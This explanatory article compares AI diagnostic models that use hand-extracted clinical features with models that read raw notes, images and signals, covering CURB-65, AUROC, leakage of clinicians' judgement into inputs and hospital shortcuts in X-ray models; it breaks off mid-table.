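# AI diagnosis from raw notes, images, speech and signals instead of hand-extracted features

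## What does a hand-extracted feature do, and what changes when it is removed?

A diagnostic model takes in information about a patient and returns a diagnosis or the probability of one. Similar models predict an event, such as death within 30 days. For decades, people decided in advance which facts the model would use. A nurse measured blood pressure or a radiologist measured the width of a tumour, someone typed the result into a field, and the model combined the fields. Many newer models take in the doctor's note, the X-ray, the recorded voice or the heart trace itself, and learn from past cases which information in it to use.

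Structured data are clinical facts in named fields with fixed units or codes, such as age in years, urea in millimoles per litre, or a diagnosis code. Raw data, which many papers call unstructured data, are notes, images, speech and waveforms as recorded, before anyone has named the findings in them. Raw data can be numeric. A ten-second electrocardiogram, the trace of the heart's electrical activity, contains 60,000 numbers if the machine samples 12 leads 500 times a second. Every number has an exact unit, but the trace is still raw because each number is only a voltage at an instant. A person or program still has to find where one wave begins and another ends, and measure the interval between those points.

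That interval is a hand-extracted feature, meaning a named quantity that a person or a fixed rule measures from the raw data. It counts as "hand-extracted" even if a program does the measuring, because people chose in advance what to measure.

### One patient, three designs

CURB-65 scores the severity of pneumonia caught outside hospital by estimating the patient's risk of death. It is strictly a prediction rather than a diagnosis, but it shows the extraction step in its simplest form. Doctors still use it, and *Pneumonia* (2025), the current guideline from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), includes it. For example, a lucid 71-year-old might have a urea of 8.2 mmol/L, a breathing rate of 32 breaths a minute and a blood pressure of 118/70.

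| Finding | One point if | This patient | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion | mental test score of 8 or less, or new disorientation | lucid | 0 |
| Urea | over 7 mmol/L | 8.2 | 1 |
| Respiratory (breathing) rate | 30 a minute or more | 32 | 1 |
| Blood pressure | systolic under 90, or diastolic 60 or less | 118/70 | 0 |
| Age | 65 or more | 71 | 1 |

The total is 3. NICE classes scores of 3 to 5 as high risk, meaning a risk of death above 15%, and advises doctors to consider inpatient care. In the study that introduced the score, *Defining community acquired pneumonia severity on presentation to hospital* (2003), 17% of patients who scored 3 died within 30 days.

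In this design, people extract the features by examining the patient and entering the values. A formula then compares each value with its cut-off and adds up the points. Anyone with the five entries can recompute the score, and a simple range check rejects a mistyped breathing rate such as 320.

The same patient also has a chest X-ray and an admission note. The X-ray is 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, so it consists of 1,048,576 brightness values. The note might read: "Cough 4 days, off food. Wife says muddled last night, clear this morning. Home oxygen. ?pneumonia, start antibiotics, bed on 7B."

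A language model, which is trained on large amounts of text to read and write free text, can take over the extraction. It reads the note, fills in the named fields, and passes them to the same formula. Here it would have to classify "muddled last night" as confusion or not. If it recorded confusion, the score would be 4.

A raw-input model has no fields for hand-extracted features. It takes an X-ray's million pixel values, or the words of a note, and passes them through layers of multiplication and addition to produce a single output, such as a 0.7 probability of pneumonia. A training program sets the multipliers by running the model on thousands of past X-rays with known diagnoses, comparing each output with the right answer, and adjusting the multipliers to reduce the difference. No value called "shadow in the right lower lung" has to exist at any stage. A clinician can rerun the model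 and get 0.7 again, but has no intermediate finding to check against the patient.

### What the form did besides shrinking the data

The obvious effect of extraction is to reduce a million values to five. It also has other effects, which nobody needed to think about while the form was in use.

A hand-extracted feature gives a finding a fixed meaning. "Breathing fast" can mean many things in a note, whereas "30 breaths a minute or more" means one thing. Definitions can still vary between users. A 2025 study, *Correlation of Pneumonia Severity Index and CURB-65 Score with Neutrophil/Lymphocyte Ratio*, gives the CURB-65 cut-offs as a rate "exceeding 30", a diastolic pressure "less than 60" and an age "greater than 65". A patient at exactly 30, 60 and 65 scores three points under the NICE wording and none under the study's. A reader can find this discrepancy in a minute by comparing the two definitions,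 but can't check two sets of a million learned weights in the same way.

Extracting features by hand also shows when information is missing. If the laboratory has not reported the urea, the field is empty and the score can't be calculated. NICE provides for this with CRB65, a version without urea for use outside hospital, which has its own risk bands. Our patient would score 2 on it, with a risk of death between 1% and 10%. An X-ray or a note has no field to leave empty, and a raw-input model will usually return an answer even when information is missing.

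Counting breaths also puts a person at the bedside, where they can see that the patient is grey and sweating. The entry can still be wrong. If someone types a breathing rate of 32 as 23, the error passes every range check and lowers our patient's score to 2, which moves them from the high-risk band to the intermediate one.

Anything not on the list was lost. CURB-65 has no place for the overnight confusion or the home oxygen, which is one reason why NICE tells doctors to use it together with clinical judgement. Sometimes the developers knew what they were leaving out. In the 2003 study, a low level of albumin, a blood protein, independently predicted death, with an odds ratio of 4.7 against 3.5 for age. Albumin was still left out of the score, while age was included, because the developers restricted themselves to what a doctor has at the first hospital assessment. In *Scalable and accurate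 deep learning with electronic health records*, Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues (2018) object more generally that choosing predictors by hand "discards the vast majority of information in each patient's record". They cite a review in which models built on electronic records used a median of 27 variables. An average patient in their own data had about 138,000 separate items on file at admission.

### From rules to raw input

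The earliest diagnostic programs used rules that experts dictated. MYCIN, built at Stanford in the 1970s, chained several hundred if-then rules to identify the bacteria behind serious infections from findings that a doctor typed in. Researchers instead derived risk scores statistically, by following patients, recording who died, and keeping the few measurements that best distinguished them from the survivors. Pneumonia has many such scores. The review *Risk Prediction Models for Mortality in Community-Acquired Pneumonia* goes back to the British Thoracic Society's rules of 1987 and includes the Pneumonia Severity Index of 1997, whose developers used data from 14,199 patients.

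Computer-aided detection extended the approach to images. From the late 1990s, commercial software marked suspicious spots on mammograms by measuring features such as the brightness and shape of a speck. Although software measured these features, they were still hand-extracted in the sense that programmers had chosen them.

Deep neural networks, which stack many layers of learned multipliers, made the programmers' list of features unnecessary. *Machine Learning for Clinical Predictive Analytics*, a textbook chapter by Weng, contrasts the expert labour of designing "limited hand-crafted features" with functions that an algorithm learns from data. Its examples include the 2016 and 2017 papers that made the method famous in medicine by applying it to photographs of the retina and skin. Rajkomar and colleagues then applied it to whole hospital records, using coded entries and free-text notes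 together. Developers now train large foundation models on broad data and reuse them for many tasks. One type, the vision-language model, is a language model that also accepts images. It can take the X-ray, the note and a typed question together and return a written answer.

### How researchers score these models

Most studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to a randomly chosen patient who does not, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The Pneumonia Severity Index reached 0.84 in the patients its developers built it on, so in about 84 of 100 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the patient who died had the worse score. The name comes from an equivalent calculation, which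 Weng gives. As the threshold for an alarm is lowered, the curve plots the share of ill patients caught against the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged, and AUROC is the area under it.

AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. A model that gave every patient half their true risk would have the same AUROC as one that gave the true risks, but it would mislead any doctor who relied on its percentages. A hospital also can't tell from AUROC how many of its alarms will be false, because that depends on how common the disease is there.

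The choice of test patients also matters. The developers of CURB-65 pooled 1,068 patients from studies in the UK, New Zealand and the Netherlands, built the score on 80% of the data and checked it on the rest. External validation is stricter because it tests a model on patients from hospitals that supplied none of its training data. *Prognostic factors and prediction models for hospitalisation and all-cause mortality in adults*, a systematic review, lists several later external validations of CURB-65 and its variants, including one in older patients with X-ray-confirmed pneumonia, of whom 13.6% died within 30 days. Rajkomar and colleagues tested their models on 21,751 hospital stays held back from training, but these came from the same two hospitals as the training data, so the test was not external validation.

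The distinction matters much more for a raw-input model than for a sum of five numbers, where it is a matter of good practice. A short piece of theory explains why.

### What comes in with the raw data

A prediction from extracted features can be written as f(φ(x)), where x is the patient's recordings and measurements, φ is the extraction step, and f turns its input into a prediction. In CURB-65, φ(x) is the short list of entries and f counts how many cross their cut-offs. Using a language model to do the extracting changes φ but keeps the same form. A raw-input model has no separate extraction step, so it is written as f(x).

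The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, compares the two. In words, no processing of a recording can add information about the disease that the recording did not already hold. In symbols, with y for the disease,

I(φ(x); y) ≤ I(x; y),

where I is mutual information, the average amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The reason is simple: anyone who holds x can compute φ(x) from it, and so can do at least as well as someone who holds φ(x) alone. *Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011) puts the result in terms of error: the best possible classifier working on features of an image cannot beat the best possible classifier working on the image.

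This is the theoretical case for raw input, but the theorem only compares features with the recording they came from. Urea is measured in a blood sample and isn't contained in an X-ray, so the theorem doesn't imply that a model with the X-ray has more information than a doctor with five numbers.

The theorem is also indifferent to what y stands for. Put h, the hospital, in its place and the same line holds:

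I(φ(x); h) ≤ I(x; h).

A scan may reveal much more about which hospital recorded it than a breathing rate or an age does, because scanners differ in make, strength and settings. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, shrank brain scans of 331 people from six centres to 12 × 12 × 12 values each, far too coarse to show anatomy in detail, and trained a simple classifier on them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.95 at identifying the centre and only 0.33 at identifying the person's sex. The study is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and its figures come from one split of the data. He estimates that the choice of split can move a centre score by 0.03 to 0.05, which is less than a tenth of the gap between the two scores. No medical AI model had processed the scans, so the information about the hospital was already in the raw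 data.

Removing φ therefore lets in both useful signal and irrelevant cues, and the cues are hard to filter out afterwards. If one hospital treats most of the severe cases, for example, the hospital and the disease are correlated in the data. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) warns that removing traces of the hospital can then also remove signal about the disease.

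The data processing inequality limits the information available to a model, but it does not determine what the model learns. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the difference with an encrypted message. The message holds exactly as much information as the plain text, since unlimited computation could recover one from the other, but an ordinary reader cannot use it. They define usable information relative to a given family of models. By that measure, processing can create usable information, as decryption does and a good feature may.

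Scarce data have a similar effect. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, study a classifier that estimates the centre of each of two groups from training examples and assigns a new case to the nearer centre. With 2,000 measurements per case, the estimated centres are slightly wrong in 2,000 directions. Compressing the measurements to 1,000 while keeping the true centres as far apart as before removes much of that error and preserves the signal. They prove that, with equal numbers of examples from each group, such compression helps for any finite training set, though the benefit shrinks towards zero as the set grows. In their simulations, it still cut errors by 5 to 6% with 10,000 examples. The benefit depends on preserving the signal, which a medical feature list that leaves out albumin does not do.

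*Deep learning and alternative learning strategies for retrospective real-world clinical data* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2019) compared networks that took in patients' measurements in sequence with conventional models that took in summaries such as the minimum, maximum and mean. For 737 leukaemia patients, the best conventional model predicted the time to first treatment with an AUROC of 0.924, against 0.805 for the network. On an opioid-misuse dataset of about 100,000 cases, the two performed about equally, with 0.909 for the network and 0.907 for the conventional model. These results illustrate the effect of sample size. They don't show what today's models can do, because the inputs were structured measurements, not images, and the researchers said their networks were not state of the art even then.

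A large model can also lose a signal that is present in its input. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) added small artificial lesions to chest X-rays. A simple classifier that received only the pixels around a lesion detected one type, a net-like pattern, perfectly in all three datasets. The summaries that foundation models computed from the whole image had lost the small-lesion signal. When the entire X-ray was shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, the simple classifier fell to chance as well. Rahbar's brain scans, at a far coarser resolution, still revealed which hospital they came from. The comparison is only tentative because the two experiments used different organs and machines, but it suggests that a hospital's mark can be spread over the whole image, where almost any model will detect it, while the sign of disease may occupy only a small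 area.

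## Are models that read raw data more accurate, or do they read the doctor's own answer?

A model that receives a whole note or recording can in theory do at least as well as one that receives a few measurements from it, but it may do worse in practice, so the two have to be tested on the same patients. Published results are mixed. Notes help most when a model has to name a diagnosis that a doctor has already described. They help less, and sometimes not at all, when it has to predict a future event. Some of the accuracy that studies credit to raw data therefore comes from the judgment of the clinicians who wrote the notes.

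### Whole records against short scores

The usual starting point is a 2018 study by Rajkomar and colleagues, which fed coded entries and free-text notes together into neural networks. It covered 216,221 hospital stays by 114,003 patients. From the records available 24 hours after admission, the networks predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.95 at one hospital and 0.93 at the other. For comparison, the researchers built an extended version of an early-warning score, which ward staff use to spot patients who are getting worse. It combined 28 factors, and its AUROCs were 0.85 and 0.86.

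To find one patient who would die, staff at the first hospital would have had to check about 7 of the network's alarms, or about 14 of the score's. The ratio was nearly the same at the second hospital. The networks also did better at predicting unplanned readmission within 30 days, with 0.77 against 0.70 at the first hospital and 0.76 against 0.68 at the second.

This comparison changed the model and its inputs at the same time, replacing a simple formula with a deep network and 28 predictors with tens of thousands of possible ones. A simple formula might have captured much of the gain if it had received the same entries. *Interpretable Predictive Models for Healthcare via Rational Logistic Regression* (2024) cites Rajkomar and colleagues to support the claim that logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, often does as well as deep networks on hospital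 records. One reason it gives is that a hospital's database typically holds only a few hundred thousand patients, which is small for deep learning. The 2018 result is good evidence for using more of the record, but much weaker evidence that the free text or the deep network produced the gain.

One patient in the study shows where some of the accuracy came from. She had breast cancer that had spread, and died ten days after admission. At 24 hours, the network put her risk of death at 19.9%, while the early-warning score put it at 9.3%, based mainly on her albumin, urea, pulse and white cell count. To show what the network used, the researchers trained separate versions on each type of data and highlighted the entries with the most weight. These included notes of fluid and infection around her lungs, the antibiotics she received, the nurses' rating of her risk of pressure sores, and the word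 "pleurx", a brand of small chest drain. The network's estimate was better in her case, but it rested partly on what her doctors and nurses had already found and done.

### Language models on admission notes and discharge summaries

Today's language models allow a stronger test because they can take in a long note without training on the task. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 generative language models with 5 older text models and 11 conventional models for structured data. Most of the records came from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The older text models needed fine-tuning (further training on thousands of labelled cases). The researchers used the leading language models "zero-shot", giving them a patient's record and asking for a probability without showing them any solved cases.

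In the most realistic test, the models predicted death in hospital from notes that doctors and nurses wrote in the first 24 hours. DeepSeek-R1, an open-source language model, reached an AUROC of 0.908, and OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 0.898. The best of the older models, GatorTron, reached 0.880. GatorTron had an advantage because its original training data included notes from the same database. But it could take in only 512 tokens (word fragments), or a few hundred words, while DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 could take in 8,192. A day of hospital notes can easily exceed 512 tokens, so DeepSeek-R1 may have scored higher partly because it received more of the text.

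The test was also small, with 200 patients, of whom 20 died. That makes 20 × 180 = 3,600 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived. Each patient who died appears in 180 of those pairs, which account for 0.05 of the AUROC. DeepSeek-R1 led GatorTron by 0.028, so ranking just one patient who died differently could have erased the lead.

More importantly for the question of raw data, both models worked from notes. The result bears on which kind of model makes better use of a note. It has no bearing on whether notes beat structured data. For that comparison, the study used records at the end of the stay:

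| Model and input | AUROC, death in hospital | AUROC, readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, structured data | 0.813 | 0.657 |
| GPT-5, discharge summary | 0.976 | 0.863 |
| GPT-5, both | 0.920 | 0.738 |
| Best trained model, structured data | 0.943 | 0.825 |
| Best trained model, both | 0.956 | 0.822 |
| Best language model, discharge summary | 0.979 | 0.876 |

DeepSeek-V3.1's 0.979 isn't directly comparable with the 0.943 of the best structured-data model, because DeepSeek read discharge summaries. A doctor writes the discharge summary when the stay is over, and by then knows whether the patient died. The researchers deleted telltale words such as "expired" and "deceased", but a summary can reveal a death in other ways, for example by describing a move to comfort care or by listing no follow-up appointments. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries contain "inherent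 temporal leakage" and describe the task as classifying documents. The structured-data model wasn't forecasting either, since it received measurements from the whole stay, but these were readings such as blood pressure rather than a doctor's account of how the stay ended. Recognising a past death in a document may help with automatic coding, but it comes too late to warn anyone.

Predicting readmission is a fairer comparison, because the summary and the measurements both exist when the patient leaves. The best language model scored 0.876 from the summary and the best structured-data model scored 0.825, which is the study's best evidence that notes contain information that the structured fields lack. The evidence is weaker because the 200 test patients included 17 who died in hospital and so could not be readmitted. A model that recognised those deaths from the summary would have had an advantage,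 whichever group the researchers put these patients in.

Adding the structured data to the summary lowered GPT-5's AUROC from 0.976 to 0.920 for death, and from 0.863 to 0.738 for readmission. An ideal classifier would never do worse with both, so GPT-5 must have failed to use some of the information it was given. Zhu and colleagues think that the additional data diluted the strongest signals. Hospitals that paste the whole record into a prompt can therefore make a prediction worse. Layout also mattered. A list of measurements worked best before the note, while measurements placed after the note worked better as full sentences. Models that the researchers trained to combine the two sources avoided the drop, but their AUROC was only 0.013 higher than with structured data alone for death, and no higher for readmission.

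Five clinicians rated the explanations for the best models' predictions on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings were highest for explanations of deaths, where the discharge summaries the models read already came close to stating the outcome. These scored 4.30 for accuracy and safety and 4.65 for clarity and usefulness. Explanations of readmissions, also based on discharge summaries, scored 2.80 and 3.13, the lowest in the study.

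The clinicians' sample also shows that a model with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. In the 100 cases, which covered both tasks and both kinds of input, the models flagged 75 patients as likely to die or return, and 60 of those flags were wrong. In 28% of the false alarms, at least one clinician found a claim that the record didn't support, such as a disease the patient didn't have. The study also attributes missed cases to flawed reasoning, but the sample contained only one missed case. The clinicians could see the true outcome while they rated, which may have made them harsher on explanations of wrong predictions.

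### Notes help with some questions more than others

Moldwin, Demner-Fushman and Goodwin, in *Empirical Findings on the Role of Structured Data, Unstructured Data*, isolated the effect of the input more cleanly. They kept the network almost the same and varied whether it received routine measurements (such as blood pressure and glucose), clinical notes, or both, all from intensive care records.

Notes beat measurements for 145 of the 172 types of diagnosis the network had to identify. The average AUROC was 0.727 with measurements, 0.768 with notes and 0.775 with both. Measurements did better than notes at predicting death in hospital, with an AUROC of 0.854 compared with 0.790 for notes and 0.848 for both. They also did better at predicting decompensation, a dangerous decline in the patient's condition, scoring 0.900 compared with 0.821 for notes.

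How the researchers defined a correct diagnosis explains much of this. They used the billing codes assigned at discharge, which hospital coders choose by reading what doctors have written, and the notes they gave the network included discharge reports. A network that finds a hip fracture in those notes is recovering a radiologist's finding. Hip fractures were among the five diagnoses that gained most from notes, along with melanoma, gangrene, secondary cancers and bleeding in the gut. Moldwin and colleagues observe that doctors document these mainly in radiology or surgery reports, and that vital signs don't directly indicate them. Diabetes without complications was the only diagnosis for which adding notes made predictions significantly worse. The measurements already included glucose, and the network's summary of the text didn't capture it.

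That summary came from Doc2Vec, an old method that compresses a note into 300 numbers. A current language model would extract more, so the deficit of 0.064 on predicting death may well be smaller now. The contrast between the two tasks is harder to attribute to the old method, because the same method was behind on predicting death but ahead on diagnosis.

A much larger study also found that notes added little to forecasts. *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* (2025) tested networks that predict whether a ward patient will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. The researchers trained the networks in Chicago and tested them on 248,055 patients in Wisconsin. The AUROC was 0.870 with 55 structured variables, such as vital signs and laboratory results. When the researchers added medical terms from the notes, the best result was still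 0.870.

One version with notes did slightly better on a second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots the share of alarms that are correct against the share of cases caught. That area rose from 0.199 to 0.208, while the same version's AUROC fell to 0.859. The second measure is more informative when the event is rare, as it was here. The study isn't a full test of raw text, because software first reduced the notes to a list of standard terms and the network received at most 360 of them at a time. However, at each moment the network received only terms from notes with an earlier timestamp.

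Text can improve a model's predictions even when no doctor wrote it. *DeLLiriuM* (Contreras, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) predicted delirium, a state of acute confusion, in intensive-care patients without using clinical notes. A program turned structured data from the first 24 hours into a short written report, which a language model then read. On 77,543 patients from 194 outside hospitals, this model scored 0.825, against 0.781 for the best network that received the structured data as numbers.

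The written report contained only facts from the table, and fewer of them, because each changing measurement had to be reduced to its minimum and maximum to fit the model's 512-token limit. The most likely explanation is that the language model's earlier training on clinical text had already linked, for example, high lactate with severe illness, which made the information easier for it to use. This is a preprint, and the two models were about level, at 0.848 and 0.845, at the hospital system that supplied the training data. Still, the study suggests that when a language model given notes is compared with a conventional model given fields, part of any difference may come from the model rather than the notes.

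*Predicting Laboratory Test Ordering in Emergency Departments* (Zhang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer benefit from text on a different kind of question, whether staff had ordered at least one of 20 common laboratory tests. It used 13,115 adult visits from a US national survey. The text consisted of the patient's main complaint and, where relevant, a description of an injury. The structured data included age, vital signs, past illnesses and manner of arrival. With gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, the AUROC was 0.764 for structured data alone, 0.801 for text alone and 0.830 for both.

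Those numbers come from the study's detailed results. Its abstract reverses the order, giving 0.78 for structured data and 0.74 for text. The detailed results are more believable because text outperformed structured data with all four statistical methods the researchers tried. Plain logistic regression reached 0.831 with both inputs, so the gain didn't depend on a complex classifier.

A few words about why someone came to hospital evidently help the model a lot. But it predicts a clinical decision, so a perfect score would mean that it reproduced what staff already do, including any unnecessary tests. Zhang and colleagues say they didn't assess whether the tests were appropriate. The model learns to give the clinician's judgement as its answer, whereas in the studies of death and diagnosis that judgement can enter through the input.

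### An X-ray has no doctor's sentence in it

Radiomics is the nearest equivalent to the CURB-65 form for images. A person or program outlines a tumour, and software calculates a fixed list of quantities from the outlined region, such as its volume, roundness and evenness of grey levels. A direct test of extraction would give those quantities to one model and the pixels of the same scans to another. Most tests of general-purpose vision-language models only supply images and count the mistakes.

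*Emergency Radiology* published one such test of GPT-5 in October 2026. According to Arab48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يفشل في امتحان قراءة صور الأشعة* (2026), the researchers took 396 frontal wrist X-rays from a public Stanford collection. They showed GPT-5 each image in a fresh conversation and asked whether it showed a fracture, yes or no. GPT-5 received no symptoms, history or examples. Two orthopaedic specialists had agreed on the right answers.

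The researchers dropped 26 images for which GPT-5 gave no clear answer, leaving 170 with a fracture and 200 without. GPT-5 found 87 of the 170 fractures, or 51.2%, and reported a fracture in 59 of the 200 normal images. Its overall accuracy was 61.6%. A program that always answered "no" would have scored 54.1%. Yes-or-no answers give only one point on the ROC curve, but joining that point to the curve's two endpoints with straight lines gives an area under the curve (AUROC) of about 0.61.

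The GPT-5 test was harder than clinical practice in some ways, because doctors examine the wrist, ask where it hurts and normally order more than one view. Another evaluation of wrist-fracture software, which Consultant360 describes, used 556 frontal and 589 side views for this reason. The GPT-5 study also tested only one version of the model with one wording of the question. On the other hand, leaving out the 26 unclear answers probably overstated the model's accuracy, because a patient whose X-ray gets an unclear answer still needs a diagnosis.

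AuntMinnieEurope's *Doubts cast on clinical readiness of ChatGPT-5* reports a similar finding. A group led by Dana Brin tested GPT-5 on CT, ultrasound and X-ray images and, in a letter to *European Radiology*, judged it far from ready for clinical use. Software built for fractures seems to do better. Morton's *AI fracture detection tools tested head-to-head* describes a comparison in which three commercial products performed moderately to very well on simple fractures, but poorly on multiple fractures and dislocations. The weak wrist results therefore show that a model can fail to use an image in which two specialists can identify a fracture, not that raw images are a poor input in general.

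By contrast, GPT-5 scored 0.976 on discharge summaries. The two tasks are too different to compare the scores directly, but GPT-5 did very well when a doctor had already described the findings and only slightly better than guessing when it had to find them itself.

### When the record already contains the answer

Leakage is information in the input that reveals the outcome but would not exist when the prediction is needed. For example, a hospital that wants to know on Monday which patients may die this week can't use a discharge summary that won't be written until Friday. Leakage raises a model's score in a study, but the gain disappears when a hospital uses the model.

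In a milder form, the information is available in time but records what the clinician already suspects. For example, the 71-year-old's admission note ended "?pneumonia, start antibiotics". A model that reads this note and returns a high probability of pneumonia may have combined the cough, the confusion and the home oxygen, or it may have relied on the word "pneumonia".

A model can score well just by copying the doctor's suspicions. Suppose that 20 of 100 patients have pneumonia, and the doctor writes "?pneumonia" in the notes of 18 of them and in the notes of 8 of the 80 who don't have it. A model that gives a high score to every note with "?pneumonia" in it, and a low score to every other note, has an AUROC of 0.90. But its scores give the doctor no new information, and it misses the same two patients the doctor missed, who most needed a second opinion.

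Traces of clinicians' decisions occur in every kind of clinical data, most obviously in notes. In the ward study, the most predictive terms included "nothing by mouth", chemotherapy and dialysis, which all reflect a clinician's decision. An X-ray may show a chest drain, which a clinician inserted after finding air or fluid around the lung. A missing value can also be informative. In the emergency-department survey, staff were more likely to record temperature, pulse and oxygen level in sicker patients, who were also more likely to have blood tests.

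Two studies measured how strong these traces are in structured records. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system*, examined 272 types of laboratory test at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of them, whether someone had ordered the test was associated with whether the patient was alive three years later. The timing of an order can also reflect concern, since staff who order a blood test at three in the morning are usually worried about the patient. For 118 of the 174 tests where the researchers could compare timing with results, the timing predicted survival better than the result did.

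Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, built models almost entirely from such traces. Using data from 42.9 million admissions, they gave their networks basic details about the patient and the admission, and the first day's charges. The charges showed which tests and treatments clinicians had ordered but contained no test results. The networks still predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.89 and readmission with an AUROC of 0.71. Rajkomar and colleagues, using full records that included notes and results, had reached 0.93 to 0.95 for death and 0.76 to 0.77 for readmission. The patients were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model can approach those scores by following what clinicians do.

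Arguably, a model should use the doctor's suspicion if it is already on file when the model runs. An experienced doctor's suspicion is evidence, and often the best available.

The reply is right about accuracy, but usefulness also depends on who receives the prediction. Write s for the suspicion on file, x for the whole input, which includes s, and y for the disease. The information in the input then splits into two parts:

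I(x; y) = I(s; y) + I(x; y | s).

The first term on the right is how much the suspicion alone reveals about the disease. The second is how much the rest of the input adds once the suspicion is known. Both contribute to AUROC. A bed manager estimating tonight's demand for intensive care across 300 patients hasn't read their notes, so both terms are useful, and even a model that only collected the doctors' suspicions would be worth having. The doctor who wrote "?pneumonia" already knows the suspicion, so can gain only from the second term.

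That doctor could even end up worse informed. In the invented example, 18 of the 26 patients with "?pneumonia" in their notes have the disease, so the doctor's suspicion is right 69% of the time. The doctor writes it for 90% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without, so it multiplies the odds of pneumonia by nine, from 1:4 to 9:4, which gives the correct 69%. If the doctor then treats a high score from the copying model as an independent opinion, the doctor counts the same suspicion twice. The odds become 81:4, or 95%, even though the score adds no new information.

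Some evidence suggests that language models can do more than repeat a doctor's conclusions. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports a study in which an OpenAI model diagnosed emergency patients from their medical profiles and histories. The model was correct or nearly correct in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. If the physicians worked from the same records, the model can't have outperformed them by copying their conclusions. It still depended on staff to take the histories. The study also compared the model with doctors, so it can't show whether models diagnose more accurately from free text than from structured data.

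The reply also holds only if the doctor's suspicion was on file before the prediction. A timestamp can't confirm this, because the record may keep only the time the note was opened. If a doctor opens a note at nine, sees the scan at noon and finishes writing at three, a study that relies on that timestamp will give the model conclusions written after the scan for a prediction at nine. The safest check is to run the model on live records without showing doctors its output, and save its input at the moment of each prediction.

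Finally, clinicians must keep behaving as they did in the training data. A late-night blood test is a sign of worry only where staff don't order one for everybody. If a hospital starts requiring the test on admission, the order no longer indicates worry, although the patients are the same. The model itself can cause such a change. Zhang and colleagues suggest that predictions of test ordering could prompt doctors to reconsider routine tests. If the prompts work, doctors will order fewer tests, and any other model that treats an order as a sign of worry will rely on a pattern that no longer holds.

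Researchers can measure much of this before a hospital buys anything. They can train a second model on clinicians' actions alone, as Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues did, and report how much more accurate the full model is on the same patients. They can also report accuracy separately for patients for whom nobody had yet recorded a suspicion. In the invented example, that group contains 74 people, two of whom have pneumonia. The copying model gives all 74 the same low score, so its AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.5.

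## Why do image models learn the hospital or the patient group instead of the disease?

The scanner, the ward, a technician's marker and the patient's age and sex can all leave traces in the pixels of an X-ray. Such a trace is a shortcut if it predicts the diagnosis in the training data without being a sign of the disease. Image models learn shortcuts because ordinary training cannot separate them from signs of disease.

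### How training produces a shortcut

A training program has the recorded diagnosis for each image but no information about which part of the image shows the illness. If a pale border and a shadow on the lung are both more common in images labeled as pneumonia, the program increases the effect of both on the model's diagnosis.

Suppose two hospitals each send 1,000 chest X-rays. At hospital A, which mostly X-rays inpatients, 30% show pneumonia. At hospital B, which mostly X-rays outpatients, 2% do. A model learns only to recognise the hospital from its scanner, so it gives every image from a given hospital the same score.

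| Hospital | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 700 | 0.30 |
| B | 20 | 980 | 0.02 |
| Both | 320 | 1,680 | |

The table gives 320 × 1,680 = 537,600 pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without. In 300 × 980 = 294,000 pairs, the patient with pneumonia comes from A and the other from B, so the model ranks them correctly. In 20 × 700 = 14,000 pairs, it ranks them the wrong way round. The remaining 229,600 pairs are ties within one hospital and count as half:

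AUROC = (294,000 + 0.5 × 229,600) / 537,600 = 0.76.

Within either hospital, the model gives patients with and without the disease the same score, so every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5. The model looks moderately good on the pooled data even though it can't help a doctor at A or B tell which patients have the disease.

The same result follows from a shorter formula. Let a be the share of pneumonia patients who come from hospital A (300/320, or 0.94) and b the share of other patients who come from there (700/1,680, or 0.42). Then

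AUROC = 0.5 + (a − b)/2.

If every ill patient came from one source and every healthy patient from another, a would be 1, b would be 0, and the model would score a perfect 1 without any medical knowledge.

Training programs usually measure error by cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. A model that gave all 2,000 patients the average risk of 16% would have an error of 0.63. Recognising the hospital lowers the error by 19%, to 0.51.

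Knowing the hospital still helps a model that has learned the real signs of pneumonia, because a faint shadow is ambiguous and the odds that a patient has pneumonia are 21 times higher at A (3:7) than at B (1:49). A sensible doctor would also suspect pneumonia more readily at A. The best possible model for pooled data from these two hospitals therefore uses the hospital as a cue. This cue becomes misleading when the association between hospital and disease changes. At a third hospital with A's make of scanner and B's kind of patients, such a model would set the odds of pneumonia 21 times too high.

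### Pneumonia, COVID-19 and collapsed lung

The numbers in this example are close to those of a real study. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources. The pneumonia label appeared on 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but on only 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana. Ranking the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861 for pneumonia.

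The researchers then trained networks on the images from one or both of these hospitals and tested them on new patients:

| Trained on | Mount Sinai | NIH | Mount Sinai and NIH pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
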